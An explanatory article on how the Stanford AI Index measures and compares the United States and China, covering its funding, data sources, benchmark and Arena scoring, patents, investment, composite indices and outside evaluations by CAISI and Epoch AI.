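# How the Stanford AI Index compares the United States and China

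## What the AI Index is and how it measures countries

The AI Index is Stanford University's yearly report on the state of artificial intelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by double digits on major tests in 2023 but reached "near parity" in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) said that the performance gap between the two countries' models "has effectively closed".

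Both statements appear in the list of takeaways at the front of the AI Index. The 2026 edition runs to 423 pages, according to the business news site Quartz, and covers research, test results, investment, jobs, medicine, schooling, law and public opinion. The US-China comparison is spread over several chapters. Each part of the comparison uses different data and a different way of counting, which affect what conclusions its numbers can support.

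### Who makes it and who pays for it

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), founded in 2019, publishes the AI Index. A steering committee of academics and industry figures leads the report, and HAI announced six new members in January 2026 (Stanford HAI, 2026). The 2026 edition lists seven staff members and researchers, two of them Stanford students.

The Index predates the institute. It began inside the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford project that started in December 2014 to assess the field periodically for a century, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018). AI100 published its first report, on urban life in 2030, in September 2016. Its reports were too infrequent to provide current figures, and Russ Altman, then its faculty director, described the Index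 as a way to get "a more continuous set of collected metrics" in *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, Stanford News' 2017 announcement of the first edition. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham conceived the Index and assembled its first committee, with Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI.

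AI companies have been involved from the start, and the early backers included a Chinese company. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese news app Toutiao helped AI100 fund the first edition. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) lists Toutiao's owner, ByteDance, among the sponsors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, the project's overview page, now describes the institute as reliant on philanthropic support. Quartz named Google and OpenAI among the 2026 edition's supporting partners.

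The committee has ties to the industry too. Its members for the 2026 edition included James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Clark, who had since co-founded Anthropic. Clark co-chaired the committee from 2019 to 2024 and now has emeritus status. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* lists Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce Research, as chair-elect. No one on the 2026 committee list is affiliated with a Chinese company or university.

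HAI calls the Index independent, but companies whose models the report compares help fund it, and some of their executives help steer it. Quartz noted this overlap but did not allege that any sponsor had influenced a figure. Outsiders can check some of the figures themselves because HAI posts the raw data behind its charts.

### Where the data come from

The AI Index takes most of its data from other organisations. Its editors turn the data into charts and write the commentary, and each US-China comparison has its own data source.

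| Comparison | Supplier | Latest period in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Epoch AI | 2025 |
| Papers | OpenAlex | 2024 |
| Patents | PATSTAT | 2024 |
| Private investment | Quid | 2025 |
| Model performance | Arena, and published benchmark scores | March 2026 (Arena) |

Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a database of AI models. OpenAlex is an open catalogue of scholarly works, and PATSTAT is the European Patent Office's worldwide patent database. Quid is a commercial data company that tracks private firms and the money they raise. Arena, formerly called LMSYS Chatbot Arena, is a public website where people vote on models' answers.

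Data missing from the AI Index's suppliers is also missing from each edition, most clearly on investment. Quid's figures cover money from private investors, but much of the money behind Chinese AI companies comes from government guidance funds, which the state sets up to seek returns while serving its priorities. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026), the chapter on investment, warns that the private figures probably understate China's total spending.

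The Index's data suppliers also change over the years. The 2018 edition counted papers in Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier. It identified AI papers by searching for the term "Artificial Intelligence" for one chart and by using Elsevier's own set of keywords for others. Because databases cover different journals and selection methods include different papers, China's share of papers in the 2018 edition is not directly comparable with its share in the 2026 edition.

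The 2026 edition of the AI Index came out in April 2026, but it covers papers and patents from 2024, models and investment from 2025, and Arena results from early 2026. Citing its Chinese patent figures as "the 2026 figures" would therefore misdate them by two years.

### How China came into the report

At the 2017 launch of the first edition, Shoham acknowledged that the report was very US-centric and needed a greater international presence. The US focus was partly due to the report's sources. The data suppliers included the job sites Indeed and Monster, and one finding Stanford advertised was growing enrolment in its own introductory machine learning course. Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* that the first report had been "heavily skewed towards North American activities". They attributed this to a shortage of partners abroad, "not an intrinsic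 bias", but the 2017 numbers have the same gaps under either explanation.

Country comparisons became a regular feature with that second edition. Shoham and colleagues compared the United States, China and Europe on the number of AI papers, how often other researchers cited them, how they were split between universities, companies and government, and how much authors moved between regions. They also compared countries' papers at a leading AI conference, added a section on government initiatives in the three regions, and used a small globe to mark pages with an international angle. Most of this concerned research. Europe published more AI papers at that time than either the United States or China.

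The next edition, *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019), again compared China with the United States and Europe in its highlights. It also linked to the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a website for comparing countries on many indicators at once.

In 2020 the editors surveyed more than 140 readers in government, industry and academia, and the AI Index (2021) reported that respondents were generally interested in using it to compare countries. In response, the editors collected more national data, especially on economics and publications, and rebuilt the Vibrancy Tool to cover up to 26 countries. One of the 2021 edition's nine takeaways was that China had overtaken the United States in citations of AI journal articles. By 2025 the takeaways included one about the two countries' models.

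### Which country a model belongs to

The AI Index attributes a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the chapter that contains the model counts, gives this rule in a footnote.

If nine authors at a university in Beijing and one at a company in Seattle publish a model together, it counts once for China and once for the United States. The editors note that this can cause double-counting, so the national totals can add up to more models than exist. The authors' citizenship does not affect the count, so a Chinese researcher at an American laboratory adds to the American total. The location of the computers that trained the model does not matter either. It is unclear from the footnote how a model is counted if it comes from a multinational's laboratory abroad, such as an American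 company's research office in Beijing. Hong Kong has its own bar, separate from China's, in the chart for 2025.

The rule applies only to models on Epoch AI's list of notable models. Epoch AI's staff pick these by hand, for example because a model advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or is highly cited. The editors caution that the list doesn't cover all AI models, and that readers should treat trends as patterns within the list. This matters when comparing the two countries, because people compiling such a list could more easily overlook a model that is well known only in China than one that the English-language press has covered. The list alone doesn't show how often that happens.

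The list also keeps changing, because Epoch AI continually adds older models as well as new ones. The 2026 edition uses a snapshot from February 12, 2026, so its total for 2024 may differ from the one in the 2025 edition. Changes in a country's output are better measured with figures from a single edition, since the difference between two editions' figures also reflects Epoch AI's revisions.

### Two ways of measuring performance

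A count of models doesn't measure their quality. To compare quality, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the chapter with the section comparing American and Chinese models, uses two kinds of measure. For each, the performance gap is the difference between the best US model's score and the best Chinese model's score, but the two kinds use different units, which people often confuse.

The older kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone can use to score a model. MMLU tests general knowledge across many subjects, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers, and the gap is a difference in percentage points. If one country's best model gets 85% right and the other's gets 80%, the gap is 5 percentage points, or five more correct answers in every hundred. But the higher score is 6.25% above the lower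 one, not 5%, and the weaker model makes a third more mistakes (20 in every hundred, against 15). A gap reported without its unit can therefore be very misleading.

Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing the leading models once those models answer nearly every question correctly, a condition known as saturation. The gap between their scores is then small, whatever their real abilities. Two models at 97% and 98% may be equally capable, or one may be far better at problems harder than any on the test. Yolanda Gil and Perrault, the co-chairs of the 2026 edition, wrote in their opening message that benchmarks were saturating and that independent testing does not always confirm the results that developers report. The second problem matters for the index because it takes scores from published results.

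Arena has no answer key. A visitor types a request, two models answer it without their names showing, and the visitor votes for the better answer. From a great many such votes the site computes a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players by whom they have beaten. The scores are useful because a lead translates into a prediction. If one model leads another by *d* points, the share of votes it should win in a direct match is

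expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With no lead, the formula gives one half. With a lead of 100 points, it gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), so voters should prefer the leading model in about 64% of matches. A lead of that size is real, but a visitor who tried both models on a single question would quite often prefer the lower-rated one.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. The scores themselves have no natural zero, so a percentage lead means very little. If two models are rated 1,100 and 1,000, the first leads by 100 points, or 10% of the lower score. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave the lead at 100 points and the expected share at 64%, but the lead would then be only 5% of the lower score. The AI Index has nevertheless reported Arena leads as percentages. Its 2025 edition gave the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked one as 5.4%, down from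 11.9% a year earlier. Readers need to convert such a figure back into points before they can work out how often people preferred one model to the other.

Unlike a benchmark, Arena has no fixed upper limit, because voters can always ask harder questions. But it measures voters' preferences, and they may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one, particularly when they cannot check the facts. Voters also choose the questions, so if most of them write in English, a model's score will mostly reflect its performance in English, even if it also does well in Chinese.

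## Who leads in models, papers, patents and money

The United States produces more notable models and attracts far more private investment, while China publishes more papers and receives more patents. The last three editions of the AI Index all show this, but the size of each lead depends heavily on how the Index's data suppliers count. The table gives the US figure first and the Chinese figure second.

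| Measure (US / China) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 61 / 15 | 40 / 15 | 50 / 30 |
| Share of AI papers | about 10% / 23.2% | 7.3% / 17.8% | not yet out |
| Share of citations to AI papers | 13.0% / 22.6% | 12.6% / 20.6% | not yet out |
| Share of AI patents granted | 14.2% / 69.7% | 12.1% / 74.2% | not yet out |
| Private investment | $67.2bn / $7.8bn | $109.1bn / $9.3bn | $285.9bn / $12.4bn |

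Each year's figures for models and investment come from the following year's edition, and those for papers and patents from the edition after that.

### Notable models

The American lead in notable models seems to have shrunk quickly. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the Index's team, reports 61 American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2023, or about four to one. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reports 40 and 15 for 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 50 and 30 for 2025, which is less than two to one.

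Chinese developers released fewer models in 2025 than in 2024, although that row appears to show their output doubling. The 2026 edition reports that releases declined in all major regions in 2025. If China's total dropped to 30, its 2024 total in the same data must have been at least 31, more than twice the 15 in the 2025 edition. By the same reasoning, the American total for 2024 must now be at least 51 instead of 40. Both figures are minimums because the country charts in the 2026 edition label only the 2025 values. The 2024 totals rose because Epoch AI later added models to its list.

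Before the revision, the 2024 count probably missed a larger share of Chinese models than of American ones. A chart of how developers release their models shows 98 notable models worldwide for that year. If at least 31 of those were Chinese, the American total could not also have doubled, from 40 to 80, unless a good number of models counted for both countries.

The 2025 figures may have the same problem. They come from a snapshot that Epoch AI took six weeks after the year ended. The worldwide count fell by three models, from 98 to 95, so later additions could easily turn the decline into a rise.

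A few companies account for much of each country's total. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025 and Alibaba 11, so one company releasing more or fewer models can noticeably change its country's count. A small specialised model also counts the same as a very large one. American models still seem to use more computing power in training, but the editors say they can't fully confirm this because American developers have not reported their figures.

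### Papers

China took the lead in research before its recent success with models. The 2021 edition put China ahead in citations of journal articles, although American researchers kept a clear lead at conferences. In 2024, according to Stanford HAI, China accounted for 17.8% of the world's AI papers and 20.6% of the citations, compared with 7.3% and 12.6% for the United States.

China's share of papers is lower here than in the 2025 edition's figures for 2023, but missing data probably explains much of the drop. OpenAlex had no country for 39.3% of the 2024 papers, a jump that the editors think reflects changes in its records of authors' institutions. These papers still count towards the world total, so the known countries' shares shrink as the unknown group grows. The American share also fell by about 3 percentage points in the same year, while the number of AI papers worldwide rose by 6.3%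 to about 258,000.

Without the papers of unknown origin, China's share for 2024 would be about 29% and the US share 12%. But this assumes that the unknown papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest, which can't be checked from the published figures.

American papers attract more citations on average. Dividing a country's share of citations by its share of papers gives about 1.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China in 2024. The missing data exaggerates this advantage, because the American share of papers fell sharply while the American share of citations barely changed. The 2023 ratios are closer to 1.3 and 1.0.

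These numbers cover only English-language papers. They omit work that Chinese researchers publish in Chinese, so the Index understates China's output by an unknown amount. An automated classifier identifies AI papers from their titles and abstracts, and each paper counts once for every country where its authors work.

The AI Index also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, a measure on which volume matters less. The United States still leads, but its count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024. China's rose from 33 to 41, with nearly all of the increase in the final year. The chart counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. Some of those probably also have mainland co-authors, so the combined total would be between 41 and 56. Counting Hong Kong as part of China may therefore eliminate the American lead of five papers.

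Part of the American decline may come from companies publishing less. Industry contributed 17 of the top 100 papers in 2021 and six in 2024, while companies were producing over 90% of notable models and disclosing less about how they built them. The 2024 list could still change, since its papers have had little time to collect citations.

### Patents

Patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents worldwide in 2024, and Stanford HAI attributes about 98,000 of them to China and 15,900 to the United States. The American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015 and has since fallen to 12.1%, while China's has risen from under 20% to 74.2% over the past decade. The editors advise caution in comparing the totals because patent rules vary between countries. A grant means that an application met one office's standard, and is weak evidence of how useful the invention is.

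Forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents, are a rough measure of influence. The United States trails China in AI patents granted but leads on this measure, with 51.9% of forward citations to China's 29.8%. The AI Index contrasts the 51.9% with the American share of grants, 12.1%, but the two figures cover different periods. The grant share is for 2024 alone, while the citations went to patents granted from 2010 to 2024. American inventors had a much larger share of grants in the earlier years, and those older patents have had longer to collect citations.

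Inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, which further complicates the comparison. China's huge number of new filings therefore raises the citation count of Chinese patents. American filings do the same for American patents, and US law encourages long reference lists by requiring applicants to disclose earlier work they know is relevant. The editors also note that researchers have questioned how well citations measure technological impact.

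Much of China's lead in AI patents reflects its lead in patents generally. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify AI patents in the records of both countries' patent offices. In tests on American patents, 97.0% of those it flagged were about AI, and it found 91.3% of the AI patents in the sample. They report equivalent figures of 40.5% and 37.5% for the US patent office's own classifier.

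By one count, China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197, a ratio of 3.8 to one. The ratio for patents of every kind was 3.9 to one. AI made up 20.5% of Chinese grants and 21.2% of American ones, so Chinese patenting was no more focused on AI than American patenting.

The definition of an AI patent greatly affects these figures. Fang and colleagues' total for China alone in 2023 is larger than the Index's total for the world in 2024. The Index's ratio for 2023 is also higher than theirs, at almost five to one.

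To test critics' claim that subsidies have encouraged worthless filings in China's patent boom, Fang and colleagues estimated the value of patents from how companies' share prices moved when the patents were granted. Investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents in both countries, which is hard to explain if China's AI patents exist only to win subsidies. But the average value was lower in China. The method also works only for companies listed on a stock exchange, and universities and state-owned enterprises hold many of China's AI patents.

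The two sources also seem to disagree about who learns from whom. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American patents than the reverse. Both can be right, because Fang and colleagues adjust for how many patents there are to cite. For Chinese patents, they calculate

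*p* = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents)

If Chinese patents make 200 citations to a stock of 1,000 American patents and 300 citations to a stock of 3,000 Chinese ones, *p* is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. Relative to the size of each stock, they cite American patents at twice the rate they cite Chinese ones, even though they cite Chinese patents more often in total. On this measure, Chinese AI patents draw on American work more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents draw on Chinese work less than other American patents do.

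### Private investment

The American lead in private investment is the largest of the four, and it is growing. It was nearly nine to one in 2023 and nearly 12 to one in 2024. For 2025, Stanford HAI reports $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, or about 23 to one. Investment grew that year by 160.2% in the United States and 32.2% in China.

A few very large deals account for much of the change. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, announced in March 2025, was more than three times China's total for the year, and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September also exceeded that total. The ratio is smaller by other measures. The United States had 1,953 newly funded AI companies in 2025 and China had 161, which is 12 to one. From 2013 to 2025, American companies received $757.3 billion and Chinese companies received $131.8 billion, or 5.7 to one.

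Quid's measure covers venture capital, private equity and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. It leaves out what established companies spend on AI from their own revenue, including much of what Google and Alibaba spend.

For China, the most important omission is money from government guidance funds. The 2026 edition gives an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The editors cite Beraja and colleagues (2024) and Luong and colleagues (2021) when describing the funds. Because the estimate runs to 2023, it most likely comes from the 2024 study.

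The $184 billion covers 24 calendar years, not including 2025, so adding it all to China's $12.4 billion for 2025 would wrongly make the two countries look fairly close. Spread evenly, it comes to about $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to the 2025 figure would give China about $20 billion and reduce the ratio from 23:1 to about 14:1. This is only an illustration, because the funds did not spend evenly and could have invested much more or less in 2025.

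Adding the $184 billion to China's private investment since 2013 would reduce the American lead to about 2.4 to one, but the comparison would still be flawed. The two Chinese totals cover different years and may overlap where guidance funds and private investors joined the same deal. The calculation would also include state money for China but not for the United States.

The Chinese state has continued to commit money since the period covered by the estimate. In March 2025 it announced a $138 billion venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, without saying how much AI companies would receive or when.

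### Combining the measures into one score

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines these measures with many others to give each country a single score. The version that Fattorini and colleagues described in 2024 covered 36 countries and used 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars. For 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21.

The tool first rescales each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

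score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The United States had 61 notable models in 2023 and scored 100 on that indicator. China had 15 and scored about 25, assuming at least one country had none. The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars to get the final score.

Four senior members of the Index team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median as its default. Research and development has a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion have 2 each, and diversity has 1. The team considered some subjects, such as education and responsible AI, relatively important but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries poorly.

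Under the default weights, notable models make up 3.7% of the final score, private investment 3.6% and patents 3.3%. China's deficit in models therefore lowers its score by about 2.8 points relative to the United States, and its deficit in investment lowers it by about 3.2 points. Its lead in patents, nearly three to one in the data the tool used, raises it by only about 2 points.

Users can change the weights with sliders. Counting only patents would put China first, while counting only notable models would give the United States a lead of about 75 points. Modest changes are unlikely to alter the top two places, but scores further down the ranking are close enough for small changes to reorder countries. The United States also leads on all three of the tool's narrower indices, including innovation (79.20 to 53.08) and economic competitiveness (59.27 to 27.09).

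The latest ranking came out in November 2025 and covers 2024. The United States scored 78.6 and China 36.95, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* listed India next with 21.59, followed by South Korea with 17.24 and the United Kingdom with 16.64. Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026.

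The scores from the two releases are not comparable, although they appear to show the American lead over China growing from 30 points to 42 in a year. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a "streamlined indicator set" for the new release. AI Spectrum India reported that the number of scored indicators had dropped from 42 to 23, and pillars from eight to seven. The change altered the rankings for 2023, moving the United Kingdom from third to sixth and India from fourth to seventh.

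A rival index from China, produced by the state-run Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China with Peking University, shows a closer contest. It covers 46 countries and uses 41 indicators. According to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49 for 2025. The gap narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025. China gained ground on indicators including patents per person, high-impact models and open-source activity, but fell further behind on venture capital.

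## Have Chinese models caught up? The findings of 2025 and 2026

Chinese models have come much closer to American ones since 2023 but have not caught up. On Arena, the American lead shrank to almost nothing by early 2025 and then grew again. Broader sets of tests mostly put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind.

### The 2025 finding

The 2025 edition compared the two countries on four benchmarks and on Arena. The AI Index reported these gaps between the best American and best Chinese scores, in percentage points:

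| Benchmark | Subject | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

On Arena, the American lead fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025.

Saturation explains part of the change on the benchmarks. Suppose one model's odds of solving any question are three times another's. On a hard test where the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 75%, a gap of 25 points. On an easy test where the weaker model scores 97%, the stronger one scores 99%, a gap of only 2 points, although the difference in ability is the same.

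Real models show the same effect. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are about 1% apart on MMLU but 9% apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer choices per question.

MMMU probably kept the widest gap because it was the least saturated of the four. OpenAI's o1, the best model of 2024, scored 78.2% on it, 4.4 points below the human baseline. On MATH, the best models were already 7.9 points above the human baseline. The images in MMMU may also have contributed to the gap, since DeepSeek's leading models at the time handled only text.

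Saturation can't explain the whole change, though. At the end of 2023 Chinese models were far behind on these same tests, so they must have improved a great deal to score nearly as well as American ones a year later. The gap on MMMU also fell by 40%, even though the best models still had room to improve on that test.

### The 2026 finding

The US-China section of the 2026 edition drops the four benchmarks and uses only Arena. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford HAI calls this a lead of 2.7%, which is the 39-point difference divided by 1,464.

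Like any percentage lead on Arena, this one means little, because adding 1,000 points to every score would cut it to 39/2,464, or 1.6%, without changing how often either model is expected to win. The 39-point lead implies that people would prefer Claude Opus 4.6 in about 56% of direct matches. The table converts the other leads to vote shares in the same way.

| Comparison | Scores | Lead in points | Lead as reported | Expected share of votes |
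|---|---|---|---|---|
| US v China, February 2025 (2025 edition) | 1,385 v 1,362 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% |
| US v China, February 2025 (2026 edition) | 1,405 v 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| US v China, March 2026 (2026 edition) | 1,503 v 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Closed v open-weight, March 2026 (2026 edition) | 1,503 v 1,454 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

The 2025 edition does not give the scores behind the 9.26% lead of January 2024. Its chart starts at 1,100, and 9.26% of a score between 1,100 and 1,200 is 102 to 111 points. With a lead of that size, the American model should have won about 64% or 65% of the votes.

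### Does "effectively closed" fit the data?

The two editions report different gaps for February 2025. The 2026 edition uses scores with Arena's "style control" turned on, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting that can sway voters regardless of content. The 2025 edition mentions no such adjustment. The editions also list different leading American models for that month, a Google model in the 2025 edition and OpenAI's o1 in the 2026 edition.

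Comparing the 1.70% in one edition with the 2.7% in the other therefore mixes two sets of scores. Within the 2026 edition's own series, the gap grew from 5 points to 39 in 13 months, as the top Chinese score rose by 64 points and the top American score by 98.

The edition's takeaway also states that American and Chinese models "have traded places" at the top several times since early 2025. The chapter doesn't date these changes, and it gives conflicting accounts of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that came closest. One passage says it trailed the best American model by 5 points in February 2025, while another says it briefly surpassed the top American systems that month.

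The published Arena chart doesn't support the claim of a Chinese lead. Its description on the web page for Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reads "U.S. models lead throughout". A brief Chinese lead could have fallen between the dates on the chart, or the editors may have had other rankings in mind. Lynch (2026) repeated the claim in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's summary of the edition, under the heading "The Lead Evaporates".

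The chapter describes a very similar gap, between closed and open-weight models, in the opposite way. Its highlights say that this gap "reopened" in 2025, after almost disappearing in August 2024, when it was 7 points. By March 2026 it was 49 points, or 3.3% in the highlights and 3.4% in the main text. The percentages probably differ because one is a share of the higher score and the other a share of the lower.

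The best open-weight model was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both comparisons were therefore between Claude Opus 4.6 and a Chinese model, and the two Chinese models were only 10 points apart. Both gaps had also grown from almost nothing, so it is hard to see why one was described as having "reopened" and the other as having "effectively closed".

There is still a good case for the editors' reading. The gap narrowed on all five measures in the 2025 edition, and on four of them it fell by more than 80%. On Arena, Chinese models also stayed far closer throughout the following year than they had been in 2023, despite a series of strong American releases. A visitor who prefers one model 56% of the time would hardly notice the difference in everyday use. "Narrowed greatly" would describe this well, but "closed" also implies that the remaining difference is negligible or still shrinking,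 and on Arena it is growing.

### Problems with Arena and the benchmarks

The 2026 edition reports serious objections to Arena, its main source. It cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers can test or swap versions of a model on Arena outside the public record. A company that privately tries ten versions and publishes only the highest scorer will score higher partly through luck. Singh and colleagues also found that some developers have more access to Arena's data than others, and that training on this data improves scores on tests derived from Arena. A high rank may therefore partly reflect training tailored to Arena.

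Voters can also favour an answer for its length, its style or the order in which it appears. The chapter doesn't estimate how these problems affect the American lead over China. They could overstate or understate the lead, which at 39 points is small enough for them to matter.

Another of the chapter's charts shows that Arena's leading scores are also close together. The top 15 models span about 46 points, and many of their margins of error overlap. Only one of the 15 is Chinese, which the comparison of each country's best model does not show.

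Published benchmark scores have other weaknesses. The editors assume that the results companies report are accurate, but developers prompt their models in different ways. For example, Google reported an MMLU score for Gemini Ultra based on a step-by-step method that other developers had not used. Models may also have seen the test questions during training.

The 2026 edition warns of "error rates up to 42%" on widely used tests, citing work by Truong and colleagues (2025) on invalid questions. The rates range from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that prove faulty. If it means that here, the share of faulty questions in all of GSM8K could be much lower than 42%. Even a few faulty questions could outweigh a gap as small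 as the 0.3 points on MMLU.

A test that replaces a saturated one eventually becomes saturated too. By early 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87% and 91.2%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, scored 87.8%. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, still ranked third, ahead of the company's much newer GPT-5.2.

### CAISI's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models itself instead of collecting published scores. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

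Two of the benchmarks were not public, so developers were much less likely to have trained on the questions. One was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The other was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the model solves the question with probability

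p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and question difficulties that best fit the models' results, giving the five fields equal weight. This method is less vulnerable to saturation than a simple average of scores because a question that almost every model gets right does little to separate them.

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Claude Opus 4.6, which led Arena in March, scored 999, or about three times DeepSeek's odds, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, or about 14 times DeepSeek's odds.

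DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models that were only about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public science test, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of benchmarks. Relative to American models, V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not included in its report.

A few months later the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it resembled Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The scores, in per cent, show how much the apparent gap depends on the test:

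| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96.4 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 98.7 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100.0 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81.0 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| CTF-Archive (cybersecurity) | 70.5 | 39.3 | 32 |
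| PortBench (software) | 78.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 |

The gap between American and Chinese models appears to have closed in mathematics but not on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as either Chinese model.

CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench's questions. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and ran the Chinese models with the settings their developers recommended. It also used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai that raised scores by 5% to 10%. The equal weighting of the five fields is a more important limitation, because someone who cares mostly about mathematics or cybersecurity would get a different lag from the same data.

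CAISI's other evaluations also found Chinese models behind, although their cost disadvantage has faded. In its first report on DeepSeek, summarised by its parent agency, NIST, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI judged the company's models worse than American ones on performance, security and cost. By 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025.

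CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly evaluated the later Kimi K3. The model beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI, the research group behind the AI Index's list of notable models, also measures performance. Single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It links older and newer benchmarks using models that have been tested on both.

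On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have followed an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months, according to an Epoch AI analysis with data up to December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models, scored 145.3, compared with 146.8 for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. These scores are uncertain, with a range of 139.8 to 153.2 for Qwen3-Max.

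Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is indirect evidence of how the two countries compare.

The 2.7% lead on Arena can be consistent with these lags of several months. The top American score rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point lead equals about five months. This conversion is rough, because scores jump when companies release new models.

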